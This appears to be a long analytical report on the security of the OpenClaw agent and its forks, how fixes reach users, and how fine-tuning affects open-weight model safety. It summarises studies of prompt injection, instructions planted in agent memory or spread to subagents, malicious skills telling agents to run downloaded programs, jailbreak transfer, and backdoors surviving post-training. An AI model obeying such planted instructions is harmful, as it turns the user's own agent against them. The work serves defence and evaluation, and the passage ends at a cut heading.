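A product built on OpenClaw can also be less safe than the original. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran 205 test cases on OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies built on it: KimiClaw, QClaw, AutoClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw. The companies designed these products mainly to be easy to set up or to run in the cloud, so their results are a poor guide to how a hardened fork would perform.

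The cases covered 13 types of activity in a computer break-in, from looking around to stealing or destroying data. Attacks succeeded in 19 per cent of cases on OpenClaw. On the products, the rate ranged from 16 per cent (MaxClaw) to 55 per cent (QClaw). But the agents ran on different models (OpenClaw's figure comes from a run with GPT-5.4 mini), so the results don't show how much of the difference is due to the product and how much to the model.

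KimiClaw allows a fairer comparison, because the researchers also tested OpenClaw with KimiClaw's model, Kimi-K2.5.

| Type of attack | Cases | Succeeded on OpenClaw | Succeeded on KimiClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement (reaching other computers on the network) | 12 | 1 (8%) | 8 (67%) |
| Obtaining tools for an attack | 14 | 2 (14%) | 8 (57%) |
| Running malicious code | 12 | 0 | 6 (50%) |
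| Stealing passwords and keys | 14 | 4 (29%) | 2 (14%) |
| Sending data out | 15 | 3 (20%) | 0 |
| All 13 types | 205 | 50 (24%) | 84 (41%) |

KimiClaw did worse than OpenClaw in ten of the 13 categories and better in two. Its web interface blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms, such as the location of the system's password file, which may explain some of its better results. Wang and colleagues attribute the worse results to KimiClaw's more permissive handling of tools and long tasks, but they didn't test that explanation. Another possible explanation is that KimiClaw can run in its maker's cloud, where different software and different neighbouring machines could have made some attacks easier.

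Some of these "attacks" were also ordinary commands. Listing a computer's network addresses counted as successful reconnaissance, although administrators do it every day. Without the two categories that consist of gathering information, 24 of the remaining 162 cases succeeded on OpenClaw and 50 on KimiClaw, which is still a gap of about two to one.

QClaw comes with a sandbox from Tencent's PC security software, but a sandbox helps only against actions its rules cover, and 12 of the 15 attempts to send data out of QClaw succeeded.

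### What hardened versions give up

SeClaw is a slimmed-down variant of OpenClaw with added defences. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* compares it with OpenClaw and NemoClaw on SafeClawArena, a benchmark of 406 attacks. The researchers planted fake passwords on each test machine and traced where they ended up. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 53.5 per cent of the time on OpenClaw, 51.7 per cent on NemoClaw and 34.9 per cent on SeClaw.

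Much of SeClaw's advantage came from not loading the plug-ins that come with some skills. These plug-ins are code that runs inside the agent's own process without going through the language model. Malicious plug-ins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw and never on SeClaw. Some of SeClaw's purpose-built defences achieved far less. Its memory checks reduced the success rate of the attacks they were meant to stop by one percentage point, and its filter for incoming text by six.

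With one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw did worse than OpenClaw on three of the four kinds of attack. The researchers suggest that the model left passwords out of the free-form messages it wrote on OpenClaw, but included them when SeClaw gave it a form with required fields. That could explain the leaked passwords, but not why the model also followed hidden instructions in documents more often, in 71 per cent of cases on SeClaw compared with 58 per cent on OpenClaw.

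NemoClaw's poor result may be partly due to the test. SafeClawArena imitates Google's online services inside the test machine instead of sending data over the internet, so NemoClaw's network rules, one of its main defences, probably had little to block.

An agent that refuses to do anything would resist every attack, so usefulness has to be measured too. Li and colleagues measured it by giving the agent an ordinary task in each of their 330 cases. In 150 cases, a web page or file contained text meant to plant a lasting instruction in the agent's memory, settings or skills. Another 150 started with the instruction already planted and tested whether the agent acted on it. The remaining 30 were attacks within a single session. The table shows averages over four models, except that NemoClaw's average excludes Gemini, which it did not work with.

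| Agent | Planting succeeded | Tasks completed | Agent acted on planted instruction | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 78.5% | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 75.7% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 74.0% | 50.9% | 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 72.2% | 35.8% | 61.0% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 52.8% | 10.5% | 50.2% |

SeClaw was the safest agent and the least useful. ZeroClaw balanced safety and usefulness better, at least with some models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, planting succeeded in 19 per cent of cases on ZeroClaw and 62 per cent on OpenClaw, while ZeroClaw completed 75 per cent of tasks and OpenClaw 76 per cent. A large gain in safety therefore doesn't always require a large loss of usefulness. But with DeepSeek V4 Pro, planting succeeded on ZeroClaw in 63 per cent of cases, so ZeroClaw's protection depended heavily on the model.

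These figures probably make OpenClaw's rivals look too safe by comparison, because Li and colleagues selected attacks that had worked in a trial run on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is also one reason the percentages should not be read as real attack rates. With either GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, planting succeeded on OpenClaw in more than 60 per cent of cases on the new benchmark, whereas attacks on those models succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time on AgentDojo, an older benchmark.

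Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, also found that missing features explained much of the difference between agents. They compared OpenClaw with two other open agents, Hermes and Agent Zero, and studied subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a job. They told OpenClaw's main agent to read out a file whenever someone mentioned popcorn, then had it start a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they mentioned popcorn to the subagent, it read out the file. A malicious instruction could spread in the same way, and the weakness also appeared with models from five other companies.

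Hermes and Agent Zero start each subagent with instructions for its own task, so a planted instruction spreads to a subagent only if the main agent includes it in those instructions. They also lack OpenClaw's long-running subagents, which could be prompted to shut down other subagents. Hermes asks the user to confirm some dangerous commands, but neither agent limits each subagent to the tools its task requires.

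Cai and colleagues call the improvement "largely a consequence of reduced feature scope rather than deliberate security architecture". Their comparison describes the designs but gives no success rates, so it can't show how much safer the two agents are. If the agents are safer mainly because they do less, adding features could remove that advantage.

### When a better model helps more than a better agent

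Users can often change their agent's model in its settings, without a fork. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran 47 attack scenarios on OpenClaw with six models. The agent resisted 17 per cent of them with DeepSeek V3.2 and 83 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6. Changing the agent can matter as much as changing the model. When Li and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenClaw acted on planted instructions in 91 per cent of cases and SeClaw in 10 per cent, though SeClaw completed far fewer tasks.

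Hardening also adds less protection when the model is strong. With GPT-5.4, moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw cut the attack success rate on SafeClawArena from 70 to 22 per cent. With Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was already 22 per cent on OpenClaw, and SeClaw reduced it by only one percentage point.

Pirch and colleagues repeated their attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models and concluded that the choice of model made little difference to many of the attacks. Their results support this for IronClaw, where the number of successful attacks fell only from seven to six with a better model, GPT-5.5. On OpenClaw, the number fell from 16 to five, so with GPT-5.5 it did slightly better than the security-focused IronClaw.

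That result probably makes OpenClaw look safer than it is. When a model refused an attack on OpenClaw, the researchers didn't rework the prompt and try again, as a determined attacker would, because they wanted to save money. They did rework one prompt on IronClaw, after Gemini 2.5 Pro had refused to reveal another user's secret, and a simple change made the attack succeed. A model's refusal is a weaker barrier than a sandbox because attackers can keep rewording the request.

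The best models also miss attacks that look like normal work. In the test by Shan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped only one of three attempts to reach files outside the agent's permitted folder. A model can't tell from a request to open a file that the file is off limits, but a sandbox can enforce the limit without interpreting the request.

### Adding protection without a fork

Developers can also add defences to an unmodified copy of OpenClaw. Users of such an add-on keep the official program and can install its updates directly, so nobody has to merge OpenClaw's fixes into a separate version. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClawKeeper*, combined three kinds of add-on:

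- **Skills** give the model written safety rules. They are easy to install, but the model may ignore them and an attacker may persuade the agent to delete them.
- **A plug-in** checks settings, records what the agent does and warns if important files change. It works only with OpenClaw and recognises only the dangers its developers anticipated.
- **A watcher**, which is a second copy of OpenClaw, follows the first one's work and can make it pause and ask the user before going on. An attacker who controls the first agent can't simply uninstall it.

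The researchers tested ClawKeeper on 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, and two people judged each result. ClawKeeper stopped between 85 and 90 per cent of the attacks in every category. Seven earlier add-ons each covered at most three categories and stopped between 45 and 70 per cent of the attacks in them.

ClawKeeper's developers wrote the test themselves, which gave ClawKeeper an advantage over the older add-ons. They also published no results for OpenClaw without any add-on. The model they used, GLM-5, would have refused some of the attacks anyway, so ClawKeeper doesn't account for all of the 85 to 90 per cent.

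Running the watcher on the user's own computer takes about as much computing power as running a second OpenClaw, while running it in the cloud means sending the agent's conversations to someone else's server. The watcher is also a copy of OpenClaw guided by a language model, so a hidden instruction that works on the first agent might work on the watcher too.

Shan and colleagues tested a simpler add-on that checks each action before it happens and holds risky ones until a person approves them. It stopped between one and eight more of the 47 attacks, depending on the model. The share of attacks stopped rose most with GPT-5.3 Codex, from 49 to 66 per cent, and only from 17 to 19 per cent with DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers have not yet studied how people use the add-on in practice, and someone who gets many approval requests may start approving them without reading them.

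An add-on may therefore be a sensible first step for people who want to keep OpenClaw's features. But it can't remove a weakness in OpenClaw's design, and the add-on's developers still have to keep up with changes to OpenClaw.

### OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw changed a great deal after most of these tests. Liu and colleagues used a version from March 2026 for their case studies, and Pirch and colleagues tested one from April and reported the weaknesses to all four projects. OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August. Rudolph (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* that the release contained about half of all the changes ever merged into the project and affected every part of the program, including security. Li and colleagues published their results in October but did not compare OpenClaw before and after the update.

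Some of the old attacks may still work on a standard installation. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register, reports that the new version has a sandbox for untrusted code but leaves it off by default, and that its new store for passwords and keys is not encrypted on disk.

The update also makes one of the two attacks that worked on every agent more relevant, because it introduced shared sessions in the cloud (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). People who share a session expect to see each other's messages there, but they don't expect the agent to reveal secrets from somebody's private conversations.

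## How fixes reach users of open agent software

Early in 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found that a malicious web page could take over a visitor's copy of OpenClaw. The agent's control page, which runs in the user's browser, accepted a gateway address from a link and sent the user's login token there without checking whose gateway it was. An attacker could put their own address in the link, collect the token, and use it to disable safety controls and run commands on the victim's computer. Even an agent that accepted no connections from the internet was vulnerable, because the victim's browser made the connection.

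The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* records that OpenClaw's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before it became public on 3 February. Releasing the fix first was right, but it protected only users who installed the new version.

### How many flaws OpenClaw has had

Published vulnerability totals for OpenClaw range from just over ten to 1,309, mostly because people count different things on different dates. A researcher normally sends the maintainers a private report through GitHub. The maintainers either close it as invalid or fix the flaw and publish an advisory, and only some advisories get a CVE number.

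*How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post by Steinberger on OpenClaw's website, gives the largest total, 1,309 reports on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. The maintainers had published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid, so 28 were presumably still open.

Three counts of published advisories are consistent when ordered by date. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, found 73 in mid-February. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 by 15 April, and *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) collected 602 published up to 15 May.

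| Date in 2026 | Published advisories | New ones per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | 73 | – |
| 28 February | 223 | 12.5 |
| 15 April | 470 | 5.4 |
| 30 April | 535 | 4.3 |
| 15 May | 602 | 4.5 |

Steinberger wrote that new reports had dropped significantly. The table is consistent with that, although the publication rate had levelled off by May.

OpenClaw has far fewer CVEs than published advisories. CertiK's *OpenClaw security report* counts more than 280 advisories but only slightly over 100 CVEs up to March. *ASTELD* (2026) cites public trackers that listed just over ten CVEs, and notes that other companies' summaries counted differently and reached higher totals. Anyone who relied on the CVE catalogue alone would have missed most of OpenClaw's published flaws.

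### Scrutiny or poor code

Steinberger attributes much of the volume to attention. OpenClaw is the most-watched agent project, and researchers can build a reputation by finding a flaw in it. Of the 109 reports that GitHub showed as critical, the maintainers closed 95 as invalid. AISLE's AI system accounted for 15 of the first 73 advisories after a couple of weeks of searching. OpenSSL's count also jumped after Heartbleed, when people began looking for mistakes that had been there for years.

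But searching only finds flaws that already exist, and many of OpenClaw's have a common cause. Of the 470 advisories, 77 concerned the part of the program that decides which commands the agent may run. This part compared the text of a command with a list of approved ones, then passed the command to the operating system's shell, which interprets text by different rules. In one flaw that AISLE found, OpenClaw treated a second command inside quotation marks as harmless text, but the shell ran it. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) used a flaw of this kind as a pattern and found three similar cases elsewhere in OpenClaw.

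Fixing such flaws one at a time leaves their cause in place. *Dangerous by default* makes this criticism of another fix, in which the maintainers removed certain characters from a folder name before putting it into the model's prompt. The article argues that the name should never have been part of the prompt's text.

Both explanations are probably right. The advisory count shows that OpenClaw had hundreds of real flaws, but a rival with ten advisories isn't necessarily safer. LibreSSL's count of six CVEs, for example, left out dozens of inherited flaws.

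### What the maintainers treat as a flaw

The maintainers were receiving a dozen reports a day and could no longer stop work to investigate each one. They wrote a security policy that states whom OpenClaw trusts and what it is supposed to do, so they could quickly close reports of expected behaviour. Steinberger's examples of these include complaints that the agent runs commands and that plug-ins execute code. An automated tool called ClawSweeper helps sort incoming issues, and other tools check new code before the maintainers merge it.

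The policy assumes one trusted person per agent. Anyone else allowed to use the agent shares its access, which Steinberger says is by design, not a hidden bug. Under this policy, an agent that tells one user another user's secret may be working as intended, although Pirch and colleagues counted this as a successful attack. "Invalid" therefore covers both nonsense and some real dangers that the maintainers consider the owner's responsibility.

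### The Trail of Bits audit

Paid experts can check for flaws that many volunteers may miss. The security firm Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw under Patch the Planet, a programme it runs with OpenAI (Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026)). ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises the recap that the project published in September. AI tools searched for flaws, and people reviewed the results and confirmed 24, none of them critical: two were high severity, 16 medium and six low. The maintainers put the fixes into version 2026.8.1, also called OpenClaw 2.0, and into 2026.7.33, an older version with longer support.

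One recurring fault was that permissions got lost as a request passed through several steps. Suppose a team shares an agent, and one member may read its files but not change them:

1. The member asks the agent to tidy up a report.
2. The gateway checks that this person may talk to the agent, and accepts the request.
3. The agent starts a subagent to edit the file, but doesn't pass on whose request it was.
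4. The file tool sees a request from the agent itself, which may change anything, and saves the edit.

Every check worked, but the last one examined the wrong identity. To prevent this, the program has to carry the original person's permissions through every step, detect any changes to them along the way, and check them again just before it acts. The auditors found that long-running agents needed these repeated checks so that someone who loses access can't keep acting through a task that has already started.

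A related flaw in ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, let a person who had published a skill for an organisation transfer or delete it after losing their rights there, according to stack.watch. The maintainers fixed the public site on 11 September, but anyone running their own copy of ClawHub has to update it themselves.

The audit found no critical flaws, but on 26 September OffSeq (2026) listed one in OpenClaw's iPhone app. The app was supposed to remember the gateway's certificate and reject any other, but its control page didn't enforce this. The flaw affected versions from 2026.7.1 until the fix in 2026.8.11, including the release that contained the audit's repairs.

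### Updates for cautious users

Webteractive's *OpenClaw 2.0* gives OpenClaw's usual pace as 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days. At that pace, fixes can reach users soon after the maintainers write them, but each update may break something, which gives users a reason to delay installing it.

The maintainers therefore introduced a slower line of releases. OpenClaw's *Extended stable releases and maturity scorecards* explains that a new one starts each month and receives security fixes backported from later versions. The first, 2026.6.33, was based on 2026.6.11. Each is supported until the next monthly release, and for at least one month. That is very short by the standards of Linux distributions, and the project describes the scheme as a step towards official long-term support.

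Pogorelec reports that version 2.0 moved users' conversations into a database, and that anyone who later returned to an older version would not see conversations created since the move. People who didn't want to risk that could install 2026.7.33 from the slower line and still get the audit's fixes.

They had to install it by hand, though, because this line can notify users of updates but never applies them automatically (OpenClaw's *Release channels*). It also leaves out the native apps (OpenClaw's *Release policy*), so choosing it would not have given users the iPhone fix. People who choose the cautious option may end up with the oldest software if they don't check for updates.

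### What OpenClaw 2.0 left off

OpenClaw 2.0 added some protection by default. According to Pogorelec, the installer stops if the owner tries to put an agent on a network without a login. But the sandbox is still off by default, and the password store is unencrypted. The browser app also keeps an unencrypted copy of part of the conversation so that it can start faster. Owners can decide who may read or join a shared session, but these controls are not a security boundary, according to OpenClaw's documentation.

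Critics such as Pirch and colleagues want agents to be secure by default, and an October test supports them. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises an experiment with version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder, though it refused one request to create a file there. OpenClaw's built-in audit had correctly flagged the set-up as a critical problem, because a small model had web access and no sandbox, but the owner had to run the audit to see the warning.

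Steinberger had given the maintainers' general answer before 2.0 came out. Steinberger said that most hardening protects against threats from other users that someone running an agent on their own machine doesn't face, and that some of it had already taken features away from ordinary users. Companies, in Steinberger's view, should give each group its own agent and turn on the sandbox. Steinberger also objects to tests that disable protections and then present the results as normal. In *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger says the researchers had given the agents administrator rights and switched off the guardrails.

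That objection is fair to OpenClaw, but it doesn't justify leaving the sandbox off. Prompt injection also threatens an agent with a single trusted owner, and a sandbox limits the damage however many people use the agent.

### Exposed and outdated installations

Estimates of how many OpenClaw agents strangers can reach over the internet vary widely. In February, Fort cited more than 42,000, of which 93 per cent were vulnerable because of their default settings. By August, *ASTELD* was citing more than 500,000, of which over 15,000 (about 3 per cent) were exploitable through known flaws that let an attacker run commands. OpenClaw had grown between the two dates, but the percentages also measure different things, since an agent can have dangerous settings without having a known coding flaw. Both sources cite other people's scans and don't explain how they were done.

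*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) provides a better measurement for Ollama, a program that many people use to run open-weight models on their own computers. The study tracked servers that anyone on the internet could reach. An open server returns its version number on request, and Ollama's developers don't patch old releases, so a server with a version number below the fixed release lacks the fix. For each of five CVEs, the researchers listed the addresses running an outdated version on a starting day and checked them again on 13 February 2026.

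Between 0.43 and 2.9 per cent of the outdated addresses had upgraded. Another 30 to 65 per cent had disappeared, and between 882 and 1,796 new addresses had appeared, already running outdated versions. The exposed servers changed mainly because people switched some off and started others.

The true upgrade rate is probably somewhat higher. Home internet addresses change, so the study might count an upgraded server as gone when it had only moved to a new address. An outdated version is also not always exploitable, because the faulty feature may be switched off. Even if the real rate were five times the highest figure, most of these servers would have gone unrepaired.

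OpenClaw's users may do better, though nobody seems to have measured this. OpenClaw offers automatic updates on some channels, and people who leave a server open to the internet are unlikely to be its most careful owners. The same method would work less well on OpenClaw now that it has a slower release line, because version 2026.7.33 has the audit's fixes even though its number is lower than 2026.8.1.

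### What is known about the variants

There appears to be no systematic study of how quickly IronClaw, NanoClaw, NemoClaw and the other derived projects fix flaws. Nobody has published a comparison of their advisories, release frequency and number of active maintainers either. Recent commits show that the best-known projects are still being developed, but maintainers can add features while ignoring a security report.

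The clearest documented case of a shared flaw is a gap in OpenClaw's security audit that Pirch and colleagues also exploited in NemoClaw. OpenClaw still had the flaw when they tested it, so the case shows that NemoClaw inherits OpenClaw's mistakes, but it doesn't show that NemoClaw is slow to adopt fixes.

A study of how fixes reach users would be fairly easy to start. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* matched 446 of the 602 advisories to the faulty code from just before the fix. NemoClaw installs a named OpenClaw version, so a researcher could compare the date of each fix with the date NemoClaw adopted a release containing it. Company products would be harder to study because outsiders often can't see which version they contain. Reimplementations such as IronClaw have no copied code to search for, so a researcher would have to test whether each attack still works.

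Linux distributions already do some of this tracking for the packages they ship. For example, the NixOS distribution's public tracker matched a flaw fixed in OpenClaw 2026.6.6 to the NixOS package and listed its three maintainers. Users of a less visible product may have no such tracker to consult.

### Code editors built from VS Code

Cursor and Windsurf, two AI code editors built from the open-source code of Microsoft's VS Code, are a better-documented comparison. VS Code uses Electron, a desktop-program toolkit that contains Google's Chromium browser engine. A Chromium fix therefore has to pass through Electron, and usually VS Code, before Cursor's developers adopt it.

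After a serious Chromium flaw became public in August 2025, the security company OX Security checked whether the code editors Cursor and Windsurf had the fix. *The curse of the fork* found that both were six major Chromium versions behind, while VS Code was up to date. The Chromium version they used contained at least 80 known flaws, several of which attackers had already used against people's browsers.

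By October, according to OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten*, the count was at least 94. Cursor had last updated Chromium on 21 March, and a build from 20 October still used the same Chromium version. To show that the delay mattered, the researchers built a page that triggered a flaw Google had already fixed. The page crashed Cursor, Windsurf and old versions of VS Code, but not the current VS Code, which suggests that outdated Chromium was the cause.

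The researchers demonstrated only a crash, though they argued that the same memory error could let an attacker run code. The count of 94 flaws also overstates the danger because, as OX Security acknowledges, a browser flaw doesn't always affect a desktop program.

OX Security reported the problem on 12 October 2025. Windsurf had not replied by publication, and Cursor answered that a crash users cause themselves was outside its programme. After press coverage and an angry thread on Cursor's forum titled *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*, Cursor's security team posted a fuller statement. The team said that a realistic attack would need the user to click something, but promised fixes by the end of October and faster updates in future. One user replied that their employer had banned Cursor over its response, and later reported in the same thread that Cursor had moved from Chromium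 132 to 138. Komodo Research's *Patch the Browser you Code in* (2025) adds that Windsurf's October release notes also listed a newer engine.

Cursor has since caught up with VS Code and fallen behind again. The figures in the table come from OX Security and two forum threads, *Can Cursor 2.7 update to VS Code v1.110?* and *Request*.

| Date | Cursor's VS Code version | Microsoft's VS Code version |
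|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1.99 | 1.103 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.105 | 1.110 |
| Mid-July 2026 | 1.128 | 1.128 |
| 13 October 2026 | 1.128 | 1.134 |

Cursor's staff say that they backport security fixes continuously and deliberately let VS Code adopt new versions of Electron first, because those updates often introduce bugs. If they do backport the fixes, the version gap overstates how many are missing. Customers can't easily check which fixes Cursor includes, and Mac users can't easily check which ones Apple's copy of LibreSSL includes.

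A fork can also fix a flaw faster than the original project. In autumn 2025 AISLE's system found that a link hidden in a commit message could run commands in VS Code after one click, with no warning. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers a One-Click RCE Vulnerability* that Cursor had inherited the flaw and that Google's newer editor, Antigravity, had it too in 2026. Cursor and Google fixed it as soon as they heard, while Microsoft took longer. AISLE had written to each company directly, so none had to notice a fix in someone else's code. The editors' worst delays were with routine updates that nobody had reported to them as urgent.

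### Malicious skills

Some attacks on agents don't depend on a flaw in any one project's code. For example, criminals have uploaded skills to ClawHub that deliver malware. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several in June, including two that stole information from Macs.

Suppose a skill is advertised as summarising invoices, but its first instruction is to download and run a "helper" program. Any agent that reads the same skill format and is allowed to run commands can follow that instruction, whether the agent is written in TypeScript or Rust. IronClaw's users have some accidental protection because it can't run OpenClaw's skills unchanged, but a user who converts a skill would convert the malicious instruction too.

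The maintainers also have no fix to pass downstream. Each marketplace has to find and remove the skill separately, and removing it doesn't delete copies already installed. Automatic scanners both miss malicious skills and flag harmless ones. Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on another marketplace, skills.sh. ClawHub's team closed more than 700 moderation cases in one month, and about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged.

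Switching to a different marketplace can create a new vulnerability. Cursor, Windsurf and other editors kept Microsoft's list of recommended extensions but download extensions from a separate registry, Open VSX. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* reports that the security firm Koi found many of the recommended extensions did not exist there. An attacker could register one of the unused names, and the editor would then recommend the attacker's extension to its users. An agent that recommends OpenClaw's skills by name but downloads them from its own marketplace could have the same problem.

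## Open-weight models and their modified versions

People can also copy and modify the language model behind an agent if its developer has published the weights. The modified models resemble hard forks, but it is much harder to pass a fix from one to another.

### A derived model as a sum

A model's weights are a list of billions of numbers. Further training, known as fine-tuning, changes many of these numbers slightly. If *W* is the base model's list and *D* is the list of changes, the fine-tuned model's list is *W* + *D*. For example, if training on medical questions moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in *D* is 0.03. Anyone who has both models can work out *D* by subtraction.

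A programmer can read a software patch to see what changed between two versions. Retraining a model to fix a flaw makes small changes to a huge number of weights, none of which means much alone, so the maintainer of a derived model can't tell from these changes whether their own model needs the fix or whether the fix would work on it.

Publishing a corrected base model also doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. The maintainer of a derived model can repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected version, but that takes computing power and the original training examples, which outsiders often don't have.

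### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws family trees from data on 1.86 million models there, using the labels that name a model's parent. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct descendants, five of them fine-tuned and 13 compressed to run on smaller machines. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own, but the family grew to 147 models over five generations. Some models are nearly 40 generations from the start of their tree.

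Several things change down the line:

- **Documentation shrinks.** The page describing a derived model is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30 per cent of these pages contain wording that marks them as automatically generated.
- **Licences loosen.** Parent and child had different licences in 15 per cent of 320,065 recorded cases, and most changes were towards fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence bans certain uses, but when a derived model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such bans.
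- **Languages disappear.** Derived models list fewer languages than their parents, and the drift is mostly towards English alone.

Sparse documentation makes it harder to pass on a correction, because a maintainer needs to know exactly which model theirs came from and what has changed since. The trees also include only the relationships that uploaders declared. Laufer and colleagues compared the models' labels and descriptions rather than their behaviour, so they can't show whether safety declines from one generation to the next.

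### Flaws in the files

Some flaws in shared models are ordinary software flaws. Many model files use a Python format called pickle, which can run code when someone opens the file. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scans had flagged for this and other dangers. Public projects on GitHub referred to 3,757 of them (22 per cent), and 419 further models were fine-tuned versions of flagged ones.

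One flagged model, which sorts text by sentiment, had more than 655,000 downloads. People had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and some of those kept the unsafe file format.

Flaws like this fit the comparison with software well. A maintainer can save the same weights in a safer format without changing the model's answers, and anyone can check that the new file contains no code. Flaws in a model's behaviour are much harder to find and fix.

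### What further training does to safety

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can weaken those refusals even when nobody intends it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless training examples severely reduced a model's safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral became less safe after training on maths problems, code and sorting text by sentiment. According to *DataShield* (2026), a model trained this way still recognises harmful requests but becomes more willing to comply with requests in general.

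A developer who checks only that a modified model still works could easily miss a loss of safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes training Kimi-Audio, a model that responds to speech, on harmless data. Harmful requests then succeeded 53 percentage points more often on one test, while accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only five points.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety varies widely between models. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested 11 public models fine-tuned from small versions of Llama and Qwen. A few had been deliberately made less safe by their makers. Eight of the 11 were less safe than the originals, and three were safer. One Qwen model's safety score rose by 18 points, but its score for answering harmless requests fell by 30, so it had probably just become more likely to refuse any request.

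Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a base model's weaknesses either. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to answer something it should refuse. Jailbreaks developed on a base model worked better on models fine-tuned from it than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models did. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that malicious behaviour an attacker has hidden in a base model can also survive a developer's later training.

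A derived model can keep its base model's weaknesses but lose its safeguards. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, whereas adding a feature to a software fork doesn't normally disable a security check in an unrelated file. People can also remove a model's safeguards on purpose, and the original developer can't stop them once the weights are public.

### Adding a correction to a derived model

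Suppose the base model's developer publishes a corrected version, *W* + *F*, where *F* is the change that fixes some unsafe behaviour. Instead of retraining, the maintainer of a derived model could calculate *W* + *F* + *D*, where *D* is the change that added the derived model's new skill. This would work only if the result had both the fix and the new skill.

It might not, because weights act in combination. Imagine a signal that passes through two weights, *a* and then *b*, each of which multiplies it. If the correction adds *f* to the first weight and fine-tuning adds *d* to the second, the signal is multiplied by:

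(*a* + *f*)(*b* + *d*) = *ab* + *fb* + *ad* + *fd*

The term *fb* is the effect of the correction alone, and *ad* is the effect of the fine-tuning alone. The term *fd* appears only when someone combines the two, so neither developer has tested a model that contains it. If both changes are 0.01, *fd* is a negligible 0.0001, but if both are 0.5, it is 0.25. A real model has a vast number of such interactions, and developers can find out whether they matter only by testing the combined model.

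In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025), Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested whether a skill can be transferred to a new base model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 on Turkish, calculated *D* and added it to Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's score on a Turkish knowledge test rose from 27.7 to 43.2 per cent, the same as the fine-tuned Llama 3.0's. The method also helped with Malagasy but not with Sinhala, which Llama 3.1 already handled better than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0.

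They then took five snapshots of another model, OLMo 2, from different stages of its original training, fine-tuned each on maths, and added the resulting changes to the other snapshots. The last snapshot solved 65.5 per cent of a set of school maths problems without fine-tuning and 75.5 per cent after its own fine-tuning. It solved 77.1 per cent with the changes from the snapshot just before it, but only 19.6 per cent with the changes from the earliest snapshot.

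Lin and colleagues call transferring changes from a newer version of a model to an older one "backporting". As with code, this becomes less reliable as the versions diverge. Git reports a conflict when a software patch no longer fits, but adding weights always produces a model that runs, however badly, as long as the two lists of weights are the same length.

Those experiments measured skills. *EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured safety, recording how often three fine-tuned models gave unsafe answers before and after a safety correction was added.

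| | Code model | Maths model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 80.2% | 47.1% | 8.3% |
| After adding the correction | 2.0% | 4.2% | 23.3% |

The correction worked for the code and maths models but made the medical model almost three times as likely to give an unsafe answer. EnchTable, the researchers' own method, adjusts the strength of the correction to limit its interference with each model's skill. It reduced the medical model's unsafe answers to 0.2 per cent, and the model answered medical questions better than it did with the best earlier method. A derived model can therefore keep both the correction and its skill, but somebody has to adjust the correction and test the result.

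### One patch for many models

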